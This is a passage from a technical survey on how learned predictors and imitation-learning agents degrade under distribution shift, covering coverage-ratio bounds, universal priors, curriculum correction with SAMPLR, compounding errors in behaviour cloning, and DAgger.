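In the casino with nine rich machines for every poor one, rich machines are 1.8 times as common as in the simulator. If the policy always pulls right in both places, only the prior changes. Even for a network with zero excess loss in training, the formula allows an extra squared error of up to 0.59. The actual extra error over three pulls is 0.29. Suwandi tightens the bound to 0.37 by replacing log₂ C with the KL divergence from the deployment prior to the training prior.

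For a family of related environments, C depends on the family's total weight. If a thousand kinds of icy road each appear in 0.001% of training episodes, the family makes up 1% of training. C is then 100 if deployment draws only from these roads in the same proportions, but 100,000 if deployment uses only one kind. The guarantee from the smaller figure applies only to the average over the family.

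### Environments left out of the simulator

If an environment has a weight of zero, both terms in the bound for that environment are infinite. No data can raise that weight in the exact mixture, because Bayes' rule updates a weight by multiplying it. If the simulator draws only fair coins, the mixture still forecasts a 50% chance of heads after a thousand heads in a row. If the simulator instead draws a two-headed coin 1% of the time and a fair coin otherwise, the two-headed coin has the larger posterior weight after seven heads in a row. Genewein and colleagues explain that for any task with positive weight, some prompt makes an ideal predictor put nearly all its posterior weight on that task, but no prompt can do this for a task with zero weight.

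A real network may still do well in an environment that training omitted, if its predictions generalise. Data compression gives some evidence on this, since a forecaster with a lower log loss can be used to compress data into fewer bits. In *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found that even small models could do well on several types of data at once, but transfer to unseen types was generally weak. Genewein and colleagues contrast these models, which had up to 20 million parameters, with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained on text. Chinchilla compressed images to 48% of their original size, compared with 62% for the image format PNG, and it also beat a specialised audio format. These figures leave out the size of the model itself. Genewein and colleagues don't know at what size such transfer begins, or how much it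 depends on the mix of training data, so an engineer who relies on it has to test it.

A finite dataset can also miss an environment that the simulator does draw. With 100 training episodes, there is a 37% chance that none has a two-headed coin. Li and Teng show that a predictor may then give zero probability to events missing from its data, which can make its expected KL divergence infinite for any finite number of episodes. The expected squared error stays finite, and the part due to limited data shrinks exponentially with the number of episodes.

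### Rare environments and rare actions together

When the system chooses actions, the simulation policy can make a branch rare even in a common environment. Suwandi works out when the rarity of the environment and the rarity of the action multiply, using an example that can be described as a casino machine. The player first sees a light, which is on for 1% of machines, and then presses a red or a blue button. Each button pays a coin half the time on every machine. The simulation policy presses red with probability 0.1, and the deployment policy always presses red. The learned approximation is exact except that it assigns a 75% chance of a coin to the red button when the light is on.

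In training, only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of episodes reach this forecast. On a machine with the light on, every deployment episode reaches it, so the ratio is 1,000. The wrong forecast adds 0.21 bits of loss whenever it occurs, but only 0.0002 bits to the expected training loss. Its squared error is 2 × 0.25² = 0.125, about 87% of the maximum under Suwandi's bound for this ratio and budget. The policy coverage ratio is only 10 because it averages over all machines.

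Suwandi splits the larger ratio into two factors:

policy ratio × (probability of the environment given the history / prior weight of the environment).

The second factor measures how much the history raises the probability of the environment. The light raises the probability of its kind of machine from 1% to 100%, which gives the factor of 100.

If the light came on only after the coin had dropped, the player couldn't tell the machines apart when making the forecast, so the second factor would be 1 and the ratio would be 10. An equally large error after red would then add 0.02 bits to the training loss, a hundred times as much, and would be much easier to notice. The factors multiply whenever the rare action and the revealing observation both come before the forecast, in either order. For example, if the player presses red, sees the light and then has to forecast another coin, that later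 forecast has the full ratio of 1,000.

Simulating more machines with the light on leaves the policy factor at 10. Suppose instead that an engineer draws a share λ of the episodes from a family of environments and, independently, follows the deployment policy throughout a share γ of the episodes. Suwandi shows that the ratio for the family as a whole is then at most 1/(λγ), which is 10 when λ is 20% and γ is 50%. The simulation policy can also react to the light, because the light is part of the history. A policy that presses red whenever the light is on lowers the ratio from 1,000 to 100 without changing the prior.

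### A prior over every computable environment

One way to avoid leaving out environments is to give some weight to every environment that a computer can simulate. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K of an environment is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that simulates it. A universal prior gives each environment a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ. Predicting sequences with the resulting mixture is called Solomonoff induction. The exact mixture's total squared error in any computable environment is at most a constant multiple of K, however long the episode.

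A learned approximation loses much of this protection, because 1/w is now of order 2ᴷ. Li and Teng prove that for any budget η there are infinitely many environments in which the squared error can be of order K + η2ᴷ. Suwandi extends this result to systems that act, where the error can be of order κη2ᴷ, with κ the policy coverage ratio. This matches the upper bound up to a constant.

The proof builds on the rare-prefix construction. There are 2ᵐ strings made of m ones, a zero and then m arbitrary bits, but fewer than 2ᵐ programs shorter than m bits, so at least one of these strings has no program that short. The environment outputs such a string and then zeros forever. Since the string is nearly as complex as the environment, the mixture rarely produces it, and seeing it nearly identifies the environment. The opening run of ones shows where the string will end, so both policies can take the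 same action until then. Afterwards the deployment policy permanently switches to another action, while the simulation policy does so in only a fraction 1/κ of episodes, and the approximation is wrong only after the switch.

A small budget permits such an approximation, but ordinary training may never produce one. The episodes also have to be enormously long, because the squared error at each step can't exceed 2. The penalty remains even if predictors must be computable. For each environment and horizon in the construction, Suwandi finds a computable predictor with an error of the same order, though with no limit on its size or running time.

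No single computable predictor can keep its excess log loss within a fixed budget at all horizons. Suwandi's argument needs only sequences of bits. For any computable predictor, a program can run the predictor at every step and output the bit to which it assigns the lower probability. The program can only approximate these probabilities, but with enough precision, the predictor assigns each output bit a probability of at most 5/8. The resulting sequence is computable, so the universal mixture gives it some positive weight w. The predictor's excess log loss after H steps is then at least 0.68wH − 1 bits, which grows without limit.

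For a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, this lower bound stays below zero for about 10³⁰ steps. A network for a fixed horizon or a predictor for a restricted class of environments can still have a small budget. But an engineer who validates a network at a short horizon can't assume that its budget holds at every longer one.

### Training data from random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, generated training data from the universal prior by running random programs in a language with seven instructions. They allowed each program 1,000 steps and 200 memory cells, and trained networks to predict up to 256 symbols of its output. Larger networks predicted better. Transformers trained only on program outputs also became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

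Most random programs produce trivial output, so training on them is wasteful. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that the mixture remains universal when programs are not sampled uniformly, as long as the sampling rule is computable and every finite beginning of a program has a positive probability that goes to zero as the beginning gets longer. Genewein and colleagues report that using a simple statistical model to choose instructions raised the yield of non-trivial programs 137-fold. They consider the theorem profoundly important because it lets engineers favour programs that resemble human data without giving up universality.

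Universality guarantees that a relevant environment has some weight, but the bounds for an imperfect network depend on how much. Li and Teng consider deployment that follows the universal prior of another programming language. They calculate that if the lengths of the shortest programs in the two languages differ by at most c bits, the budget's contribution to the error can grow by a factor of up to 4ᶜ, which is about a million when c is 10. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that their programs, unlike human text, don't necessarily favour tasks that people care about, and suggest mixing data from the programs with human text.

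### Simulating rare environments more often

Li and Teng's theorem supports such mixing, and also supports oversampling any rare but important family. If the family makes up a share λ of the training episodes, the extra squared error averaged over the family is of order log₂(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was in the original mix. The same formula holds for the original mix, with 1 − λ in place of λ. The theorem also covers fine-tuning a model on a new task while replaying some of its old data.

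Raising the share of two-headed coins from 1% to 20% lowers the multiplier on the budget for them from 100 to 5, but it also changes the target of training. After three heads in a row, the ideal forecast for another head is 83% under the new mixture, compared with 54% under the old one. On fair coins, the ideal forecaster's excess loss rises from 0.01 to 0.32 bits per episode. If two-headed coins remain rare in deployment, the network will overestimate the chance of another head after a run of heads. The engineer can restore the old target by weighting each episode's loss by the environment's old frequency divided by its new one. But this also returns the two-headed coins' share of the loss to 1%, so the network trains on more examples of them without any better guarantee from the same budget.

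If the training data have category labels, Li and Teng propose minimising the largest excess loss of any category. Each category's guarantee then depends on its own error instead of its frequency, and the network doesn't need the labels in deployment. Reducing the excess loss on one category can still increase it on another. For example, over long runs of tosses, no forecaster can keep the excess loss much below one bit for both kinds of coin.

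Li and Teng also analyse training on a power p of each episode's log loss, which penalises rare disasters more heavily. In the bound, the p-th root of η/w replaces η/w, although η now measures the excess in the powered loss. The bound also gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the episode length. They present both methods as initial approaches and report no experiments with them.

### Curricula and the wrong prior

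Engineers often can't tell in advance which environments a network needs more of. In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, Jiang (2023) argues that drawing simulated environments at random also fails, because as the space of possible environments grows, the agent is less likely to be able to learn from a randomly drawn one. A *curriculum* instead picks environments based on the agent's performance. Prioritized Level Replay, for example, stores environments with high estimated *regret*, the gap between the best achievable reward and the agent's own, and trains the agent on them.

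Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) study the resulting bias in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*. For example, if a self-driving car can't see black ice, a curriculum that favours icy roads may teach it to expect ice everywhere and drive very slowly in fair weather. They show that the bias disappears once the history has fully revealed the environment, provided that the curriculum and the deployment prior include the same environments. By contrast, a learned approximation's own error grows as the history reveals a rare environment, because the factor for that environment is largest once it has been revealed. Rare environments therefore still need enough simulated episodes, even when the prior is corrected.

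In one experiment, an agent crosses up to eight rooms and eats either an apple or a banana. The apple is correct in 70% of episodes and earns 3 points, and the banana is correct in the other 30% and earns 10. The agent can't tell which is correct, so it should always choose the banana, which averages 3.0 points against the apple's 2.1. If a curriculum makes the apple correct more than 77% of the time, the apple becomes the better choice during training. The regret-seeking curriculum kept switching which fruit was correct, and its agents scored worst. Agents trained on episodes from the true distribution levelled off at about 1 point, because crossing the rooms was too hard to learn without a curriculum. The best results came from letting the curriculum choose the rooms while drawing the correct fruit from its true distribution.

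That simple fix works because the fruit matters only at the end. Ice affects the entire drive, so it helps to let the curriculum choose icy tracks. Jiang and colleagues designed SAMPLR, short for Sample-Matched Prioritized Level Replay, to allow this without biasing the agent's decisions. It has four steps:

1. The curriculum chooses a track, and the agent drives on it and builds up a history.
2. A *belief model* calculates how likely each arrangement of ice is, given the history and the deployment prior.
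3. A second simulator copies the car's exact physical state, draws new ice from those probabilities and applies the agent's action.
4. The agent trains on the reward and next state from the second simulator.

The curriculum thus changes only how often each history occurs, because the deployment prior still determines what follows it. This is the same precaution as drawing the bandit machine according to its probability given the history when an episode starts partway through. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the agent becomes nearly optimal on the highest-regret environments under SAMPLR, its decisions are nearly optimal in every environment possible under the deployment prior. Training directly on the deployment prior guarantees this only on average.

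Tests of the method used simulated Formula 1 tracks. The deployment distribution puts ice on about 6% of track tiles on average. The table shows average returns over ten training runs, first with that distribution and then with more ice.

| Chance of ice on each tile | No curriculum | Curriculum alone | Curriculum with ice drawn from the deployment prior | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
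| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR's advantage over the alternatives was statistically significant at 40% ice and above, and it performed about as well as the best of them under normal conditions. Agents trained with the uncorrected curriculum saw less ice than those trained with the other methods, the opposite of the shift in the overcautious car example. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this happened because ice-free tracks offered higher returns and therefore higher regret. An engineer should measure which way a curriculum has shifted the environments.

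The experiment had a perfect belief model, because the second simulator could calculate the exact probability of ice. A learned belief model would add errors. SAMPLR also requires a simulator that can return to an exact state, and an engineer who knows the deployment prior or can estimate it from samples. If the prior in the belief model is wrong, the agent learns to act optimally for the wrong mix of roads.

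## Training an imitator on an expert's histories alone

Engineers often have only records of an expert at work, and no simulator in which to vary the policy or the environments. *Behaviour cloning* trains a network on these records to predict the expert's next action from the history so far, then lets the network act. The expert is the simulation policy, and the trained network, or *imitator*, is the deployment policy. A cloned network drove a vehicle on public roads as early as 1989. But in *Symphony*, Igl, Kim and colleagues (2022) at the self-driving company Waymo found that cloned models of human road users often collide or leave the road, even after training has minimised their loss. This section assumes that the expert acts only on what the record contains, because an expert with hidden information causes separate errors.

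### The quadratic worst case

In a simple example, a car can either drive straight or swerve. Driving straight keeps it where it is, and swerving moves it from the road to a ditch or from the ditch back to the road. Each step that ends on the road earns one point. The expert never leaves the road, so its records contain only driving straight. The imitator swerves by mistake on 0.1% of road steps. It also always drives straight in the ditch, and training doesn't penalize this because the records contain no steps there.

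Let e be the imitator's error rate on the expert's histories, meaning the probability that its action differs from the expert's, averaged over the H steps of an episode. Until its first mistake, the imitator's history is one that the expert would have produced. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most eₜ, the error rate at that step on the expert's histories. From then on the imitator can lose at most one point per step, and so at most H points. Adding over the steps gives

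lost return ≤ Σₜ eₜ × H = eH × H = eH².

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is a loss of 10 points out of 100. The car loses 4.9 on average, because many of its mistakes come late in the episode. An imitator that swerves only at the first step, in 10% of episodes, has the same average error rate and loses exactly 10. If the imitator had learned to swerve out of the ditch, it would lose about 0.1. With 1,000 steps and the same error rate, the car that stays in the ditch loses 368 points out of 1,000.

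The bound holds even though the coverage ratio is infinite, because the imitator has to make a mistake to reach the ditch.

Such traps are more likely when the input includes the previous action. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that learns to brake whenever it has just braked, because this almost always predicts a human driver's next action. If a driver switches pedals once in 100 steps, an imitator that always repeats the last action has an error rate of only 1%, but once it stops at a light it never starts again. Spencer and colleagues attribute the problem to covariate shift combined with limited data or a limited model, whereas earlier work attributed it to confusion about causes. If the record contains every variable, a sufficiently expressive network could recover the expert's policy from unlimited data covering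 every situation.

### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems by whether the imitator can represent the expert's policy and whether the expert visits the states that the imitator reaches. In the table, C is the coverage ratio computed on states, and u is the largest loss of return that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. The analysis assumes unlimited data.

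| Regime | Can the imitator represent the expert? | Does the expert visit the imitator's states? | Return that cloning can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not necessarily | None, once the error rate reaches zero |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, with a ratio of at most C | At most CueH or eH², whichever is smaller |
| Hard | No | No | Up to order eH² |

In the car example, u is one point. If gusts of wind sometimes blew the expert into the ditch, and the imitator was there at most five times as often as the expert, the bound for 100 steps would be 0.5 points instead of 10. In the hard regime, only further access to the expert can reduce the worst case to order eH, for example through the DAgger algorithm, in which the expert labels the imitator's own histories.

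Spencer and colleagues also tested plain cloning on benchmarks from recent imitation papers. It did very well when they put no restrictions on the model, which places these benchmarks in the easy regime. A method's success on them is therefore poor evidence that it can handle compounding errors.

### Counting episodes instead of steps

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead worked out how much return an imitator loses after training on n expert episodes with log loss. They assume that the expert is deterministic, that its policy is one of the N policies the imitator can represent, and that the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R. With probability at least 1 − δ,

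lost return ≤ 8R × ln(2N/δ) / n.

The bound on the loss, as a fraction of R, does not depend on the length of an episode. With 1,000 candidate policies, 10,000 expert episodes and 95% confidence, the loss is at most 0.85% of R, whether an episode has 100 steps or 10,000.

The proof counts the episodes in which the imitator disagrees with the expert at least once. Let p be the probability of such an episode. p is the same whether the expert or the imitator generates the history, because the two histories are identical up to the first disagreement. An episode with a disagreement loses at most R, so the expected loss is at most pR. Minimising the log loss summed over each episode is equivalent to maximum-likelihood estimation of the expert's distribution over whole episodes. Standard theory for such estimates then bounds p by a term of order ln(N)/n at any horizon.

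This is compatible with the quadratic bound. With an error rate of 0.001 per step, the car makes a mistake in about 10% of 100-step episodes and 63% of 1,000-step episodes. If the share of episodes with a mistake instead depends only on the number of training episodes, the car's error rate per step falls as the horizon grows.

The loss therefore depends on the horizon H only through R and N. The logarithm of N can stay constant as H grows if the same weights choose the action at every step. The loss then doesn't depend on H if an episode earns a single point for finishing a task, since R is 1, and it grows linearly with H if every step can earn a point, since R equals H. With separate parameters for each step, the logarithm of N also grows with H, so the loss is again quadratic in H when every step can earn a point. Earlier work had shown that no method can avoid quadratic growth in this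 case using expert records alone.

Foster and colleagues also prove lower bounds. For any n and H, there is an environment with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method loses at least a constant times H/n, even if the method can query the expert during training and a single wrong action lowers the return by at most one point. Experts that randomise are harder to imitate, with a loss of order √(σ² ln N / n) plus a smaller term, where σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices change its expected return. Since σ² can be as large as R², reducing the loss to a fixed amount can take on the order of H² episodes when every step earns a point, even if the method can query the expert.

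The experiments varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and on the Atari game Beamrider, and rescaled the rewards so that the expert's total stayed the same. The horizon had little effect on the gap between the expert's reward and the imitator's, and in Beamrider the gap shrank slightly as episodes got longer. The gap did grow with the horizon in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complex network. In all of these tests the imitator had the same architecture as the expert, so it was able to represent the expert's policy, which isn't guaranteed when the expert is a human.

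### When no available policy matches the expert

Suppose training has to choose between two policies, and 1% of episodes are unusual. Policy A matches the expert in the usual episodes, but in the unusual ones it gives each of the expert's actions a probability of only 25%. Policy B is perfect in the unusual episodes, but in the usual ones it gets the first action wrong half the time. A's expected log loss is 0.02 bits per step, while B's is 0.99 bits per episode. If episodes have 20 steps, A has the lower loss, at 0.4 bits per episode. If they have 100 steps, A's loss is 2 bits, so training selects B, and more data makes this choice more certain. B makes a mistake in about half of all episodes, compared with 1% for A.

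Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study this problem for cloning in general, including next-token prediction in language models. They compare the imitator's distribution of episodes with the expert's using the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that share no episodes. Log-loss training can select a policy whose distance is of order H times that of the best policy available. If some policies give zero probability to actions the expert takes, the result can be arbitrarily worse. Smoothing the loss with the expert's action probabilities prevents this but leaves a factor of about H.

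Every method that trains by adding up a separate loss for each step has a worst-case factor of at least order H, even with unlimited data. The example used to prove this has separate parameters for each step, and its best policy is at a distance of only 2⁻ᴴ from the expert. The proof therefore doesn't establish how large the factor must be when the best policy is far enough from the expert to matter.

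The expert's records contain enough information to do better. The ρ-estimator, a statistical method, compares candidate policies on whole episodes and keeps the factor constant at any horizon, but the search it requires is impractical for large model classes. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant factor for a simple class of models with fixed features. When there are only two possible tokens, extra computing time can gradually lower the factor.

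### Continuous actions

When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, an imitator almost never outputs exactly the expert's number, so nearly every episode counts as flawed and counting them is useless. The imitator's performance depends instead on whether its small deviations grow. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that they can grow exponentially even in problems that seem benign. In the paper's construction, the expert and the environment are smooth and deterministic, and the effect of any disturbance dies out exponentially, with or without the expert in control.

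One lower bound applies to imitators whose action is a smooth function of the current state, possibly with random noise that does not depend on the state. For any method that trains such imitators from expert records alone, at least one problem in the family considered has a deployment error of order 1.05ᴴ times the achievable training error, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. The multiplier is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

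A simplified version shows why. Let x be the deviation from the expert's path and u the imitator's correction. At each step the deviation becomes either ρx + u or −ρx + u, where ρ is slightly more than 1 and the sign is a fixed property of the environment. The expert never deviates, so the sign cannot be learned from its records. Close to the path, a smooth policy's correction is roughly kx for some number k, so each step multiplies the deviation by about k + ρ in one environment and k − ρ in the other. For any k, at least one of these factors has a magnitude of ρ or more, so the deviation grows there. The full proof uses a pair of two-dimensional systems in which making no correction is safe, but imitating the expert on its own path leads to instability in one of them.

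If the environment itself can amplify disturbances, the multiplier can reach order 2ᴴ, and no training method or type of policy avoids this with expert records alone. But these are worst cases. Foster and colleagues saw no such growth in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions.

Some policies outside the smooth class do better. In *action chunking*, the imitator chooses several actions at once and carries them out before it reads the state again. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that if the environment damps disturbances on its own, long enough chunks keep the deployment error within a constant multiple of the training error at any horizon. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the system's stability constants.

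The common explanation that chunking helps by leaving fewer decisions in which to make mistakes is at best incomplete. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) tests policies that make a new decision at every step but base it on an older state, and finds that they perform about as well as chunking.

### Disturbing the demonstrator

When the environment amplifies disturbances, the training data have to change. One option is to add random noise to the expert's actions as the machine carries them out, so that the records show how the expert recovers. In the car example, a random jolt would put the expert in the ditch, and the next recorded action would be the swerve back to the road. The engineer doesn't need the expert again after this one round of data collection.

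Zhang and colleagues analyse a version that records the expert's intended action, without the noise, and leaves some episodes undisturbed. Recording the noisy action would add errors to the labels. The undisturbed episodes matter because noise shifts the expert's average path. The paper constructs two experts that an imitator can tell apart perfectly after one clean episode but, with high probability, cannot tell apart after seeing only noisy ones. An imitator trained only on noisy episodes then has an error at least on the order of the fourth power of the noise level.

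The noise spreads the expert's states most in the directions in which the system amplifies disturbances. An imitator's own mistakes would grow in the same directions, so the noise does not have to reach every state. The analysis requires smooth dynamics and an expert that can bring the system back after a disturbance. Simchowitz and colleagues reach the related conclusion that if the expert's states are spread out smoothly enough, plain cloning multiplies the training error by a factor that grows only linearly with the horizon.

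Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, a running task, strong enough noise improved the imitator about as much as more complicated methods that collect data in several rounds. On Humanoid, some of those methods did worse than plain noise. Noise combined with action chunking worked well in a task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, with 50 expert episodes.

This remedy must be applied while the expert is acting. Igl and colleagues could not use it, because their demonstrations were recordings of ordinary traffic.

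### Adding data from a weaker policy

Companies often have plenty of records from a mediocre policy and few from an expert. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (Chang, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) introduces MILO, which uses the mediocre records to fit a model of how the environment responds to actions. MILO then trains a policy inside this model to produce states and actions that resemble the expert's, penalizing it for entering situations where the model is uncertain. In practice, the penalty is the disagreement among several networks trained to predict the same responses.

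In the car example, records of a bad driver who spends half the time in the ditch would be valuable because they would show that a swerve leads back to the road, even if the driver seldom swerved at the right moment.

The extra data only have to cover the states and actions that the expert produces. With m state-action pairs from the expert and M candidate cost functions, the lost return is, with high probability, at most

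8H² × (model uncertainty on the expert's states and actions) + 2H × √(ln(2M/δ) / (2m)).

In the kinds of model that Chang and colleagues analyse, the first term shrinks to zero as the extra data grow, given such coverage. The bound assumes that the uncertainty estimates are never too small, and that the true dynamics, the true cost function and the expert's policy are among the candidates.

In the main test, on Humanoid, MILO had 100 state-action pairs from an expert that scored 3,248 and a million transitions from a policy that scored about 1,505. MILO imitated the expert successfully, while cloning failed on the 100 pairs alone and produced a poor policy when it also used the million transitions. But 100 pairs are a tenth of a 1,000-step run, so we can infer little from this comparison about how cloning would do with a normal number of expert episodes.

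### Detecting drift

The loss on held-out expert episodes sometimes predicts how well the imitator will perform in deployment. Foster and colleagues found that log loss tracked reward closely over one training run on Walker2d. Mean squared error tracked it less closely, and some versions of the network had almost the same error but quite different rewards. In simulations of Simchowitz and colleagues' construction, however, the imitator performed worse as training went on, even though its validation loss fell.

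Failure also depends on the controller that carries out the policy's actions. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, analyses robots whose low-level controller moves the joints towards the positions that the policy outputs. The bound on failure depends on the validation loss multiplied by how strongly the controller amplifies errors. A stiff, weakly damped controller can therefore fail more often than a compliant, well-damped one, despite a lower validation loss.

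An engineer who can run the imitator should look for these signs:

- The lost reward per step increases as the runs get longer.
- The imitator repeats its previous action more often than the expert does.
- A classifier can distinguish the imitator's states from the expert's, especially late in an episode. Igl and colleagues use such a classifier to discard unrealistic simulated drives.
- Several imitators trained on the same records disagree about what to do next.

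The last two can also serve as warning signs in deployment. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies imitators with a rule for stopping partway through an episode when the environment's dynamics may have changed. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends checking data coverage, the length of the history or action chunk, training choices and changes in deployment before attributing a failure to supervised learning itself.

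### When expert records are enough

When actions are discrete and the expert is deterministic, an engineer can use held-out episodes to bound the imitator's expected loss in deployment, provided that the environments stay the same. The bound is R times the expected share of episodes in which the imitator disagrees with the expert at least once. If none of 1,000 held-out episodes contains a disagreement, the expected loss is below about 0.3% of R with 95% confidence. If the share stops falling as the data and the network grow, the network probably cannot represent the expert, or the record lacks something that the expert used.

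With continuous actions, the engineer also needs to know whether deviations fade while the imitator is in control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if they fade exponentially, the deployment error is at most a constant multiple of the training error at any horizon. Deviations that fade under the expert may not fade under the imitator, so the engineer can test for this by nudging the system while the imitator controls it and measuring whether it returns to its path.

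## Generating new histories with the learned system itself

An imitator that leaves its expert's path needs training on its own histories. But the final version's histories don't exist until training ends, and each round of retraining changes them. The usual solution is to train a network, run it, label the histories it produces, and train again.

### DAgger

The best-known procedure of this kind requires an expert who can say, for any history, what the next action should be. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, call it *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation:

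1. Record some episodes in which the expert acts, and train a first policy to imitate them.
2. Run the current policy for some new episodes.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken at each step of those episodes.
4. Add the labelled steps to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

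Suppose an engineer runs the cloned car from the earlier example, which never leaves the ditch after a swerve, for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. Across all episodes, the car is in the ditch for about 4,900 steps. The expert labels each of these steps "swerve", and the retrained network can return to the road one step after a mistake. The car then loses one point per mistake instead of all the remaining points.

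Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, using a human expert and a simple linear controller that steered from the screen image. Extra laps by the expert didn't reduce the cloned controller's falls off the track, because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger collected one lap per round, and its controller almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from further away, so its records contained no examples of getting past an obstacle at close range. The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where accuracy per letter rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. In that task, the previous predicted letter is the only part of the input that depends on the system's own behaviour.

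The expert can also take over at each step of a new episode with some probability. In the Mario game, halving this probability every round worked slightly better than giving the learner full control after the first round. Ross and colleagues suggest that early learners with full control got stuck in one place and filled the data with those moments. Reducing the probability by only 10% per round slowed learning considerably.

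The Mario expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It is better for an expert like this to label histories without acting in them, because its actions would put hidden information into the record.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee for DAgger comes from *online learning*, where a learner commits to a policy in each round before seeing that round's loss function. The learner's *regret* is its average loss minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. A *no-regret* method is one whose regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, even if an adversary chooses the losses.

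In DAgger, the loss in round i is the disagreement with the expert on histories that policy i produces. Call the loss of policy i on these histories its own error. Suppose for now that the expert only labels. Let ε be the average loss of the best single policy on the histories from all rounds, and let γ be the regret. Then

smallest own error ≤ average own error ≤ ε + γ.

The first inequality holds because a minimum can't exceed an average, and the second follows from the definition of regret. So if one policy could imitate the expert on all the collected histories and the regret is small, then at least one policy in the sequence imitates the expert well on its own histories.

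Cloning lacks this result. A policy with own error e over H steps loses at most ueH in return, where u is again the most return that one wrong action can lose if the expert then takes over. For the car, with e = 0.001, this limit is 0.1 points, compared with 10 under the quadratic bound. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uH if episodes per round are unlimited, but with u²H² in the basic analysis if their number is fixed.

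The guarantee doesn't ensure that the last policy is good. If 20 policies have an average own error of 2%, one of them could be wrong on 40% of its steps, and that one could be the last. The engineer can either run the candidates and compare them, or draw one of the 20 at random for each episode, which gives an expected error equal to the average.

Even the best policy in the sequence can be poor. Suppose an expert keeps a car in the middle of a road by steering fully left when the car is right of centre and fully right when it is left of centre. The learner can't see the car's position, so at every step it outputs the same steering number, between −1 (fully left) and 1 (fully right). If the number is positive, the car drifts right and every new label is −1. Training on all the data with squared error sets the number to the average label, which pulls it back towards zero. After many rounds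 it stays close to zero, with a squared error of about 1. No other fixed number would have done much better, so the regret vanishes even though the learner steers badly. Here ε is large because the learner's policies are too simple.

Low regret also depends on the training method. DAgger chooses the policy that best fits all past data, a rule known as follow-the-leader. Ross and colleagues rely on the rule's no-regret property for *strongly convex* losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. If the learner above could output only −1 or 1, the rule would keep switching between the two. Each policy would be wrong at nearly every step of its own episodes, while the best fixed choice would be wrong on about half of all the data, so the regret would stay near one half. A deep network's loss isn't strongly convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't directly cover deep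 networks.

The factor u can also be as large as the horizon. If a single wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, the expert's later labels are useless and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

Sharing control with the expert also weakens the guarantee. If the expert acts at each step with probability β, the learner controls a whole episode of H steps with probability (1 − β)^H. The proof can relate the collected histories to the learner's own only once β is below 1/H. If H is 100 and β starts at 1 and halves every round, β first falls below 1/H in round eight.

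### A transformer trained partly on its own histories

When a simulator can calculate the best action, labels take almost no effort to produce. Wang and colleagues use such labels in their bandit, pricing and stock-ordering problems. They train a transformer for 130 iterations, each with newly drawn environments. In the first 50, a fixed decision rule generates all the histories. After that, the rule generates one third of them and the current transformer the other two thirds. Unlike DAgger, the procedure trains only on the newest batch.

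Wang and colleagues kept a share of fixed histories because running the transformer takes longer. Since one policy generates each history from start to finish, the coverage ratio for the transformer that produced the new histories is at most 1.5 at any horizon. The final transformer is slightly different, so they bound its test error using the distance between its histories and the fixed rule's, weighted by one third, and the distance between its histories and the previous transformer's, weighted by two thirds. The second distance should be small if training changes the network slowly.

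For comparison, they trained other transformers on the fixed rule's histories for all 130 iterations. From iteration 50 onwards, the transformers trained on mixed data lost significantly less reward than those trained only on the fixed rule's histories, both in linear bandits (where the reward is a linear function of the action) and in stock ordering. Mixed data also helped when they used the decision-pretrained transformer's architecture on a 20-armed bandit. Since the environments, labels and number of iterations were the same in both runs, the improvement came from changing the histories.

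On a multi-armed bandit, results were similar when the fixed rule supplied 10%, 33% or 66% of the later histories, but worse at 90%. Replacing the fixed rule with a standard bandit algorithm, or with an equal mixture of the two, made little difference to the final result.

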